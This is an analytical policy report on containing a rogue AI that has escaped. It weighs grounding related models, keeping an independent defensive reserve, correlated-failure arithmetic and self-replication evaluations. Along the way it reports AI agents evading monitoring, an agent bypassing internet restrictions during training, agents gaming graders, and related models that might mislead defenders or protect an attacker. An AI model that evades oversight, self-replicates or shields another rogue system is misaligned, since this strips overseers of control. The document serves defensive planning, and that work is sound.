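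The most serious objection to the displacement argument is that perhaps officials should want customers to switch. If the withdrawn models share the rogue AI's fault and a competitor's model does not, customers who switch become safer even if the competitor is less careful in general. The difference in risk in the formula is then negative, so displacement reduces the danger. A customer using the new model for security work would still face its ordinary weaknesses, such as a tendency to obey hidden instructions, but those may be easier to test for than a fault that nobody has yet identified.

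## Keeping separate AI systems for defense

Defenders may still be able to use AI after grounding the suspect models if they have other models available. Hugging Face had to find a replacement during the July attack, and it advised other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. AI systems prepared this way form a defensive reserve that defenders can keep using while other systems are off.

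Gruetzemacher's response plan calls for countermeasure AI at an early stage, so it assumes that something like a separate defensive system already exists. Soon after the rogue AI escaped, a government following the plan would need another AI it could trust, probably before anyone knew what was wrong with the rogue one.

He also argues that officials are more likely to authorize drastic containment when they know the damage will be manageable. He is discussing shutdowns of power and networks, for which he wants governments to prepare food and medicine supplies, but the same reasoning applies to AI. A developer has less reason to delay a grounding if its customers can keep reading their logs with another model. The danger is that officials could be just as confident in a reserve that was planned but never made ready.

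Aviation has a precedent for exempting essential services from a grounding. On September 11, 2001, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered about 4,500 aircraft to land because of the hijackings. It grounded most civilian flights until September 13 but still let military and emergency medical flights take off. Controllers already had a special call sign for medical flights, so they did not have to create that category during the crisis.

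The danger in 2001 came from people who might seize an aircraft, so officials could safely exempt an air ambulance if they knew who was flying it. In an AI grounding, the model itself is under suspicion, so an order that keeps some systems in reserve for defense has to exempt particular models. Exempting approved users, as the government did in June when it let some organizations regain access to Mythos 5, is not enough.

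### What a reserve needs

The reserve must have a different origin from the models it replaces. That rules out earlier versions of those models, adapted copies, and products that other companies have quietly built on the same base model. To check, a buyer would need to know the base model, the main sources of training data, and whether the supplier used another developer's model in training. Suppliers often treat these details as trade secrets, so a government that wanted reliable reserves might have to require disclosure.

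Where the defensive systems are hosted also matters. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that failures can become correlated when essential institutions share models, infrastructure or decision processes. Two unrelated models in one data center would both stop if the rogue AI broke into it or the government cut its power. Defenders who reach their reserve over the internet could also lose access to it if officials shut down networks to contain the rogue AI.

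The safest arrangement is therefore to run an open-weight model on the defender's own machines, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. But a large model needs expensive hardware, and a company that buys enough for an emergency will leave much of it mostly idle the rest of the time.

Defenders also need to test the reserve on the work it would have to do. They could give it the logs of an old intrusion and compare its account with what staff already know. This would also show whether its guardrails block real attack data. Hugging Face discovered only during the attack that the guardrails on its first-choice models did. Testers could also plant instructions in the logs and see whether the model followed them. Each test applies only to the version tested, so an automatic update from the supplier could invalidate the results.

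Outside testers may find flaws that the owner has missed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the repairs. A hospital buying a reserve would be even less able to check a supplier's assurances itself.

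How much evidence defenders need about a reserve model depends on what it can reach. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies heavily on sealed environments and monitoring while a model is in training, because it cannot yet count on the model to behave well. The model's own behavior matters more once people use it for real work. A reserve model would work on live systems during an attack, so defenders should want at least as much evidence about it as a careful developer wants before a public release.

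Even a well-tested reserve AI system should start with limited permissions, reading logs and suggesting which accounts to disable while staff make the changes. It could still wrongly report that systems are safe, so it is useful only to a team that can question its conclusions.

Using a reserve model for defense takes people who have worked with it before. In August, OpenAI said it expected models to do most security work soon, including defense against other models. Companies that also hand most of this work to models may have few staff left who can check a substitute or manage for a few days without one. Regular drills would help, particularly if the team had to work with the reserve model while the usual one was off.

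A government or an industry group could keep a shared reserve of defensive AI systems for hospitals and small businesses that lack the engineers to maintain their own. This would be cheaper than each of them buying the hardware and testing the model alone, but one fault in the reserve could leave them all without a working defense at the same time.

### Why a third supplier adds little

Engineers who design backups for nuclear plants have long faced a similar problem. A second pump helps if the first one breaks, but not if a flood ruins both. Since the 1970s, engineers have used the beta-factor model to estimate that risk. It splits each unit's chance of failure, q, into a part due to causes that affect every unit and a part due to causes specific to that unit. The shared fraction is β, or beta. For n units, the model gives

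chance that all fail ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Here βq is the chance that a shared cause disables every unit, and ((1 − β)q)ⁿ is the chance that all n units fail from separate causes.

The same calculation works for AI lineages, which are lines of models descended from the same training. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each lineage has a 10 percent chance of containing a dangerous fault, and that 30 percent of this risk comes from a shared cause, such as a training method that every developer uses. There is then a 3 percent chance that the shared cause makes every lineage faulty, and a further 7 percent chance that each lineage has a fault of its own. With two lineages, the chance that both are faulty is 3 percent plus 7 percent of 7 percent, or about 3.5 percent.

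| Number of lineages | Chance that all are faulty, if independent | Chance that all are faulty, if 30% of the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.0% |

If the lineages were independent, each new one would make a total failure ten times less likely. With a shared cause, the third lineage lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, and adding more cannot bring it below 3 percent. Defenders would gain more from choosing two lineages with less in common. Reducing the shared fraction from 30 to 10 percent would lower the risk with two lineages to about 1.8 percent, well below the table's figure for three.

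These figures describe the risk before anything has gone wrong. In the scenario, one lineage has already proved faulty, which makes a shared cause more likely. On the same assumptions, the chance that a reserve from a second lineage is also faulty is 3.5 divided by 10, or about 35 percent, compared with 10 percent if the lineages were independent. Adding a reserve from a third lineage reduces the chance that both reserves are faulty to about 30 percent.

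Information about the cause would help far more. If investigators could show that the rogue AI's fault was specific to its own training, with no shared cause, the risk for a single reserve would drop from 35 to 7 percent. A developer deciding whether to let defenders switch to another company's model should therefore first look for signs of a shared cause, such as similar behavior in that company's models.

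Nobody has measured β for AI models. Engineers often use values of 10 percent or less for industrial equipment, so 30 percent may be too pessimistic. However, AI models can learn from each other's output, which could make shared failures more likely than in industrial equipment. The calculation also treats a shared cause as affecting every unit, but a flaw in a popular data set might affect two developers and not a third. In that case, a third supplier would be worth more than the table suggests. It would also help with ordinary problems, such as an outage or a refusal to process attack data.

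### How independent the lineages are

AI developers collect much of their training data from the same public web pages, and many use reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and an automatic grader rewards success. Any developer's model can learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task properly. The Hugging Face attack grew out of agents trying to pass a test, so a competitor's agents trained under similar pressure might have a similar problem, even if the two companies shared no code.

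Developers can also train their own models to imitate another company's model by collecting its answers in bulk. This practice, called distillation, doesn't require the original model's weights. In 2026, the US government accused a Chinese developer of copying Anthropic's technology. The accusation alone doesn't prove this, and the government has an interest in protecting American companies. But if it is true, a security team that replaced an Anthropic model with that developer's might be using a partial copy of the model it had just switched off.

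It is uncertain how much of a fault would survive such copying. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on those lists, and it also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. Some harmful tendencies spread in a similar way. The effect appeared when both models shared a base model, but generally not when they had different ones.

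When a company distills a competitor's answers into its own base model, the new model is less likely to pick up tendencies that nobody can see in the data. It could still pick up visible ones, such as ignoring instructions in order to finish a task, if the answers include examples of an agent doing so. Sharing a base model is therefore a stronger reason to exclude a model from the reserve than having trained on some of a competitor's answers.

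Even teams that share only an assignment tend to fail in the same cases. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on a popular idea in safety engineering, that if separate teams wrote the same program, their mistakes would not coincide. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, worked separately from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor.

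Knight and Leveson ran every version on one million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions had failed independently. In two cases, eight versions failed at once. Some programmers had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

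Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, partly because its programmers were students. The experiment also tested small programs with ordinary bugs, so it cannot show how often two AI models would share a dangerous tendency. But the result undermines the assumption that separate development is enough to make failures independent. A second version can still be useful, since most failures in the experiment affected only one program.

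Language models also tend to make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Defenders could check for this by giving pairs of candidate models the same security tasks and counting how often both models miss the same intrusion. They could then choose the pair whose mistakes overlap least, even if one model is slightly less accurate. The test would reveal shared blind spots, but not whether both models would protect an attacker.

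The reserve could also include tools that are not language models. For example, a rule that raises an alarm when someone uses a planted credential shares no training with the rogue AI, so the same training fault will not make it fail. The rule can do only that one job and cannot explain what the intruder did next, but it is more independent of the rogue AI than another company's frontier model would be.

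### What defenders give up in capability

An open-weight model kept in reserve for defense is usually weaker than the best models. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best models on cyber tasks.

The longer a company keeps the same reserve model, the further it falls behind the best models. Suppose a company picks a model that is five months behind the best ones, spends two months testing it, and then keeps the same version for six months. By the end, the reserve is 13 months behind. Replacing it more often would narrow the gap, but each replacement would need new tests, and the staff would have to learn how the new model behaves.

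A lag matters most when defenders are looking for undiscovered flaws, because a rogue AI at the frontier might exploit one that the reserve can't find. Reading logs is less demanding, and GLM-5.2 was good enough to reconstruct what hundreds of more advanced agents had done at Hugging Face. Defenders also know their own networks and can give the reserve records that the attacker may never have seen. A somewhat weaker model may therefore be able to trace an intruder even if it can't find the flaw the intruder used.

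A competitor's hosted frontier model could avoid most of this gap, but its developer might switch it off or its guardrails might block the work. A well-prepared company could use the hosted model for the hardest tasks and keep an open-weight model as a backup. That would cost more, and the company would have to test two models and ask two suppliers how they trained them.

Capability and independence can also conflict. A small developer may catch up quickly by training on a leading model's answers, so the open-weight model that scores highest on a test of hacking skill could also have the most in common with the models under suspicion. A government choosing a national reserve might do better with a less capable model whose training it can trace.

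### OpenAI's September pause

In September 2026, OpenAI did something close to a partial grounding of its own models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* gives the company's account. On September 20, an agent in a training run that was meant to have no live internet access sent questions to an outside chatbot. The run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

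OpenAI considered the incident much less severe than some earlier ones, but it was the first since the company tightened security after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. The model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned release OpenAI canceled around the same time, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI scraps debut of AI model as it sets new guardrails*.

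The scope depended on the models' capabilities rather than how closely they were related. OpenAI had found a gap in the barriers around its models, and any sufficiently capable model with tools might have used it, whether or not it shared the first model's training. Setting the scope by capability makes sense when the barriers are at fault. It would be less useful if the danger came from a fault in training, because a small model from the same family could have that fault while a more powerful model from another family did not.

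The pause did not cover less capable models or uses without tools. Its wording could also have covered customers' agents, but the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" on October 1. Customers therefore probably kept the released models throughout, so the pause offers no evidence about how they would cope without them.

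OpenAI's conditions for ending the pause were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more security testing. Before training resumed, teams of AI agents tested the strengthened barriers and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the testers as "our strongest models", but the company has not made clear whether they were the models it had paused.

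Whether OpenAI used the paused models would matter to anyone designing a reserve. If it did, it judged that even suspect systems could do defensive work under strict confinement. If it used other models, it had something like a reserve, though those models came from the same developer and may have had much of the same training.

An earlier pause is a better guide to restoring models in stages. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company later restored a more limited way of running code and assessed each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work into secured environments. After a grounding, a government could similarly restore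 models to security teams first.

The restart was slow even within one company. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads for Astra, OpenAI's next major model, were still waiting for environment upgrades. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

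OpenAI could wait in both cases because it controlled the machines and no AI had escaped. It lost research time, but its customers could keep working. In the scenario, the rogue AI would still be breaking into servers while security teams waited for permission to use their models, so the teams would need the reserve from the first hours of the grounding.

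## What decides between the positions

Both sides want to stop the rogue AI before it spreads too far to recover from. They differ on how likely the related models are to share its fault, how much harder containment becomes without those models, how fast the rogue AI spreads, how many users switch to something riskier, and whether defenders have an independent reserve. A developer wouldn't know any of these precisely in the first hours of an emergency, but it could still work out how likely a shared fault would have to be for grounding to be safer, and which of the other unknowns would change that threshold most.

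### The break-even probability

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the rogue AI escapes containment if defenders fail to remove it and it keeps spreading. If the related models keep running and are loyal, meaning that they honestly do the work defenders give them, the rogue AI escapes 10 percent of the time. If they keep running and share its fault, it escapes 60 percent of the time, because they mislead the teams using them or join the attack. If the developer grounds them, defenders work more slowly and the rogue AI escapes 18 percent of the time. Displacement raises this to 19 percent, because some customers move to models that the rogue AI can take over more easily.

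If p is the chance that the related models share the fault, leaving them running gives

chance of escape = 10% + (60% − 10%) × p

This reaches 19 percent when p is 18 percent. Grounding is the better choice if a shared fault is more likely than that, and the worse choice if it is less likely. For any other set of numbers, the rule is

break-even p = (escape if grounded − escape if running and loyal) / (escape if running and faulty − escape if running and loyal)

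The result depends heavily on how well defenders cope without AI. If grounding raises the chance of escape to 35 percent before displacement, the total is 36 percent and the break-even probability rises to 52 percent. A developer that put the chance of a shared fault at 30 percent should ground the models in the first case and leave them running in the second. Two advisers could agree on the chance of a shared fault but disagree about grounding the models, because only one of them thinks security teams can manage for a few days without AI.

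Displacement has much less influence unless it is very large. Each additional percentage point it adds raises the break-even probability by two points. Displacement would have to add 18 points instead of one to raise the break-even probability from 18 to 52 percent without any change in how defenders cope.

The chance of a shared fault also varies among the related models, so a developer should not apply one figure to all of them. It might put the chance at 90 percent for copies running on the rogue AI's own weights and 10 percent for a version from two years earlier. In the first example, it should ground the copies and keep the old version. Defenders could then use the old version for some of the copies' work, so grounding the copies would weaken the defense less.

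The calculation includes only escapes. Grounding also harms customers who have nothing to do with security, which is a reason to set the threshold for grounding higher. But a faulty model left running could leak a hospital's records without helping the rogue AI, which is a reason to set it lower.

### Restricting the models or replacing them

A developer can also leave the related models running with read-only access. Suppose this raises the chance of escape from 10 to 12 percent if the models are loyal, because they become slightly less useful, but lowers it from 60 to 30 percent if they are faulty. In the first example, full access is best if the chance of a shared fault is below about 6 percent, restriction between 6 and 39 percent, and grounding above 39 percent. In the second example, grounding is never best, because even if the models were certainly faulty, restricting them would leave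 a 30 percent chance of escape, compared with 36 percent for grounding.

Restriction comes out ahead on these figures because they are based on the assumption that removing permissions prevents much of the harm. If the main danger is a false all-clear, the choice is again between running the models and grounding them.

A defensive reserve makes grounding safer, so less suspicion is needed to justify it. Suppose the reserve is slightly weaker than the grounded models, and the rogue AI escapes 12 percent of the time if the reserve is loyal and 60 percent if it is faulty. The table adds one percentage point for displacement throughout.

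| What defenders have during the grounding | Chance of escape | Ground the models if the chance of a shared fault is above |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, but they cope fairly well | 19% | 18% |
| No AI, and they cope badly | 36% | 52% |
| A reserve certain to be loyal | 13% | 6% |
| A reserve with a 35% chance of being faulty | 30% | 40% |

The 35 percent in the last row comes from the earlier invented example of two lineages with a shared cause of failure. A reserve this likely to be faulty still helps defenders who would cope badly without AI, since it lowers the rogue AI's chance of escape from 36 to 30 percent. But defenders who would cope fairly well without AI are safer leaving the reserve off unless its chance of being faulty is below 12.5 percent.

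### How the speed of the attack changes the answer

The chance of escape during a grounding depends partly on how far the rogue AI spreads while people do the work that AI did before. If the number of machines it controls keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

growth = 2^(time taken / doubling time)

Suppose defenders need six hours to analyze the attack with AI and three days without it. These figures are also invented, though they fit Hugging Face's claim that AI turned days of work into hours.

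| Doubling time | Growth in 6 hours | Growth in 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1.4-fold | 64-fold |
| 1 week | 1.03-fold | 1.35-fold |

An attacker that starts with 100 machines and doubles every 12 hours has about 140 when the faster team finishes and 6,400 when the slower one does. If it doubles every week, it has 103 and 135 at those times. A team that can clean 103 machines can probably clean 135, so the loss of AI hardly matters against the slower attacker. The slower team faces at least twice as many machines as the faster one whenever the doubling time is 66 hours or less.

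The growth would eventually slow as the attacker ran out of vulnerable machines. The example also assumes that defenders can't act until they finish the analysis. At Hugging Face, the team cut network access before it had fully reconstructed the attack, and defenders who can do the same will lose less if their analysis is slow.

A fast attack also makes trusting a faulty model more dangerous. Suppose staff believe a model's false report after six hours that the attacker is gone, and discover the mistake on the fifth day. An attacker that doubles every 12 hours has by then grown about 1,000-fold, compared with 64-fold during three days of work without AI. Speed is therefore as good a reason to withdraw models that are probably disloyal as it is to keep models that are probably loyal.

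### What evaluations say about self-replication

No evaluation has measured how fast a rogue AI would spread in the real world. Existing tests measure whether a model can copy itself, or another model, to a new machine under conditions the testers chose. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper from the AI safety group Palisade Research, distinguishes a model's propensity to replicate from its capability to do so. The rogue AI in the scenario has already shown the propensity, so the capability tests are the relevant ones.

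The best models' success rate in Palisade's replication tests rose from 6 to 81 percent in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. The researchers had told the models to replicate and which machines to attack, and those machines had weak defenses. Palisade then ran a simulation in which every copy kept replicating as quickly as in the tests and never ran out of targets. It produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, a doubling roughly every 53 minutes if it started from one. Palisade calls this an upper limit, not a realistic baseline.

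The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a more cautious conclusion in December 2025. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success on the institute's replication tests had risen from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. But AISI thought models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they had trouble getting and keeping access to computing power. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* stresses that the improvement appeared only in controlled, simplified environments.

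A frontier model is also hard to move. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, says that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would be very noticeable. The copies would also need powerful processors, so defenders would have fewer machines to search.

Smaller models avoid some of these problems. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman reported experiments at Anthropic with models that might run on cheap household devices. They found that small models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to overcome this by the end of the year if the models kept improving at their historical rate. A replicator built on a small model might be slow, with "a doubling time of days", but it would have no central point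 to switch off.

The experiments did not show a small model spreading by itself. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* notes that only models too large for the target devices could complete the sequence. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the announcement, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility worth considering but said nobody yet knew how likely it was.

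*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous properties in AI, two of them on replication. One found weak evidence that AI systems can replicate and the other found weak evidence that they can't, so the reviewers rated the evidence "speculative". The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, so the review is unlikely to have deliberately understated the danger. But it only covers models available up to mid-2025, so it misses most of the improvement that Palisade measured.

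If a doubling time of days is about right, the growth example falls between its two extremes. An attacker that doubled every three days would grow by 6 percent in six hours and 100 percent in three days. Defenders without AI would then have almost twice as many machines to clean. This would be a serious loss, but a reserve or extra staff might make up for it. A rogue frontier model could be faster than this if it took over data centers, or slower if its size made it easier to detect. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* quotes Anthropic's view that slow replicators would be "a bellwether for more aggressive, faster ones".

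### Whether caution favors grounding

If a developer cannot estimate any of these numbers, caution alone doesn't favor either grounding the models or leaving them on. The developer can reverse either decision later, but an escape in the meantime may be permanent. The developer still has to judge which choice makes an escape more likely, and can use the break-even calculation to do so.

Experts disagree about how permanent an escape would be. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, who thinks the world is rapidly approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". O'Reilly replies that Palisade's test environments were "like soft jelly" and that the results might look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Uuk and colleagues warn that people might be unable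 to detect the most severe incidents, trace their source or recover from them. If O'Reilly is right, defenders could correct more of their mistakes, including an unnecessary grounding. If Ladish is right, the harm from either a faulty model or a weakened defense could be permanent.

Reversibility does strengthen the case for a short grounding if the developer can learn something in that time. Suppose the developer can test the related models for the fault in 12 hours, on its own sealed machines, while customers are cut off. An attacker that doubles weekly grows by about 5 percent in that time, so the developer can then restore the models that pass, having lost little. An attacker that doubles every 12 hours would be twice as large by the end of the test, so the same grounding would weaken the defense much more.

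This argument works only if the test gives a useful answer before the delay does serious damage. METR estimates that a full investigation would take weeks or months, and the June shutdown lasted 18 days. These durations suggest that a grounding officials can lift in principle may last through the whole emergency. A fixed expiry date, with new evidence required for any extension, would make the claim that a grounding is reversible more credible.

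### What officials would not know

The break-even calculation also assumes that officials know they are fighting a rogue AI and which models it is related to. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency in which the players at first knew neither. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the president's senior national security advisers. About a third of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts.

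In the first turn, a cyberattack has disrupted vehicles, drones, robots, water and power across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss what to advise the president. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents with unknown goals carried out the attack, have spread through digital systems around the world, and are taking over factories.

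The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilize against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so guessing who was responsible was dangerous, but waiting to find out also did harm.

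Grounding related models raises the same problem, because officials cannot identify those models until they know which AI is attacking, or whether an AI is attacking at all. Suppose they estimate a 40 percent chance that a rogue AI from a particular developer is responsible and, if it is, a 40 percent chance that the developer's other models share its fault. If those models are loyal in all other cases, the chance that they are faulty is 16 percent, just below the 18 percent threshold in the first example. Proof that the developer's AI is responsible would raise that chance to 40 percent and reverse the decision, even without new evidence about the other models themselves.

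The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. Grounding a model family would not qualify, because it has little purpose if the attacker is a foreign army. It could even hinder security teams that were using those models to strengthen defenses.

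In every run, the players wanted to shut down systems that the attacker might have infected, but they doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk, which companies controlled them, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They were thinking of robots and infrastructure rather than AI models, which a developer can usually switch off more easily. But to ground every adapted copy of a model, a government would also need to know where those copies were running.

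At least some players in every run argued that defending against future AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI. This shows that the concern is common among people who think about such emergencies, but not that they are right, because the exercise recorded their recommendations without testing whether any would have worked. Many players also thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but in the scenario it had already spread around the world before they could act.

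### What measurements would help

Developers could measure how often related models share a fault by recreating past incidents. They could put each related model in the situation where the original model misbehaved, with the same instructions and tools, and record how often it did the same. OpenAI, for example, could recreate the point at which its agents found Hugging Face's credentials. A single incident would provide little evidence, but results from dozens of faults would show whether a shared developer, base model or training method best predicts a shared fault. Models may behave differently if they recognize a test, so a low rate would be weaker evidence than a high one.

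Response exercises could measure how much worse containment gets when defenders lose AI. Organizers could stage the same simulated intrusion on a closed network for many security teams, randomly assigning them to work with their usual models, with a reserve, or with no AI. They would compare how long the teams took to cut off the intruder and how many of its footholds they missed. Another group could work with a model that the organizers had secretly altered to protect the intruder. That group's results would replace the invented 60 percent, and the other groups' results would replace the 10, 12 and 18 percent.

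*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes crisis games in 2023 that randomly varied what experienced national security officials knew about a rival power's use of AI. The differences had no observable effect on the players' strategy. The games concerned nuclear crises and did not take any AI away from the players, but a similar design could test whether officials with a reserve are quicker to order a grounding.

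Officials are also willing to take part in such exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France that used the same RAND method as Robot Insurgency. Each put 15 to 20 senior officials in the role of cabinet members. Researchers can learn from such discussions which facts officials ask for before they decide, but they would also need a technical exercise to measure how long it takes to find an intruder.

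The speed of an attack will be harder to measure responsibly. Testers can use closed networks with realistic defenses and report how soon monitoring detects the attacker, but they cannot release a replicating AI on the internet. Uuk and colleagues conclude that realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties may be impossible to obtain safely. During an emergency, defenders could estimate the attacker's doubling time by counting newly compromised machines every few hours. The count would be incomplete, but it might still distinguish an attacker that doubles in half a day from one that takes a week.

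Developers could measure displacement from their own records. When a hosted model goes down for a few hours, companies that route requests between suppliers can see which customers wait, which switch to an older model, and which go to a competitor. Counting customers would avoid the problem with the June figures, which counted tokens. A survey of security teams would also be necessary, because a grounding, unlike an outage, would make customers suspect the model.

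Drills could show whether a reserve is ready, but not whether it is independent. Comparing the intrusions each model misses would reveal only shared blind spots, so testers should also include tasks that give one model a reason to protect another.
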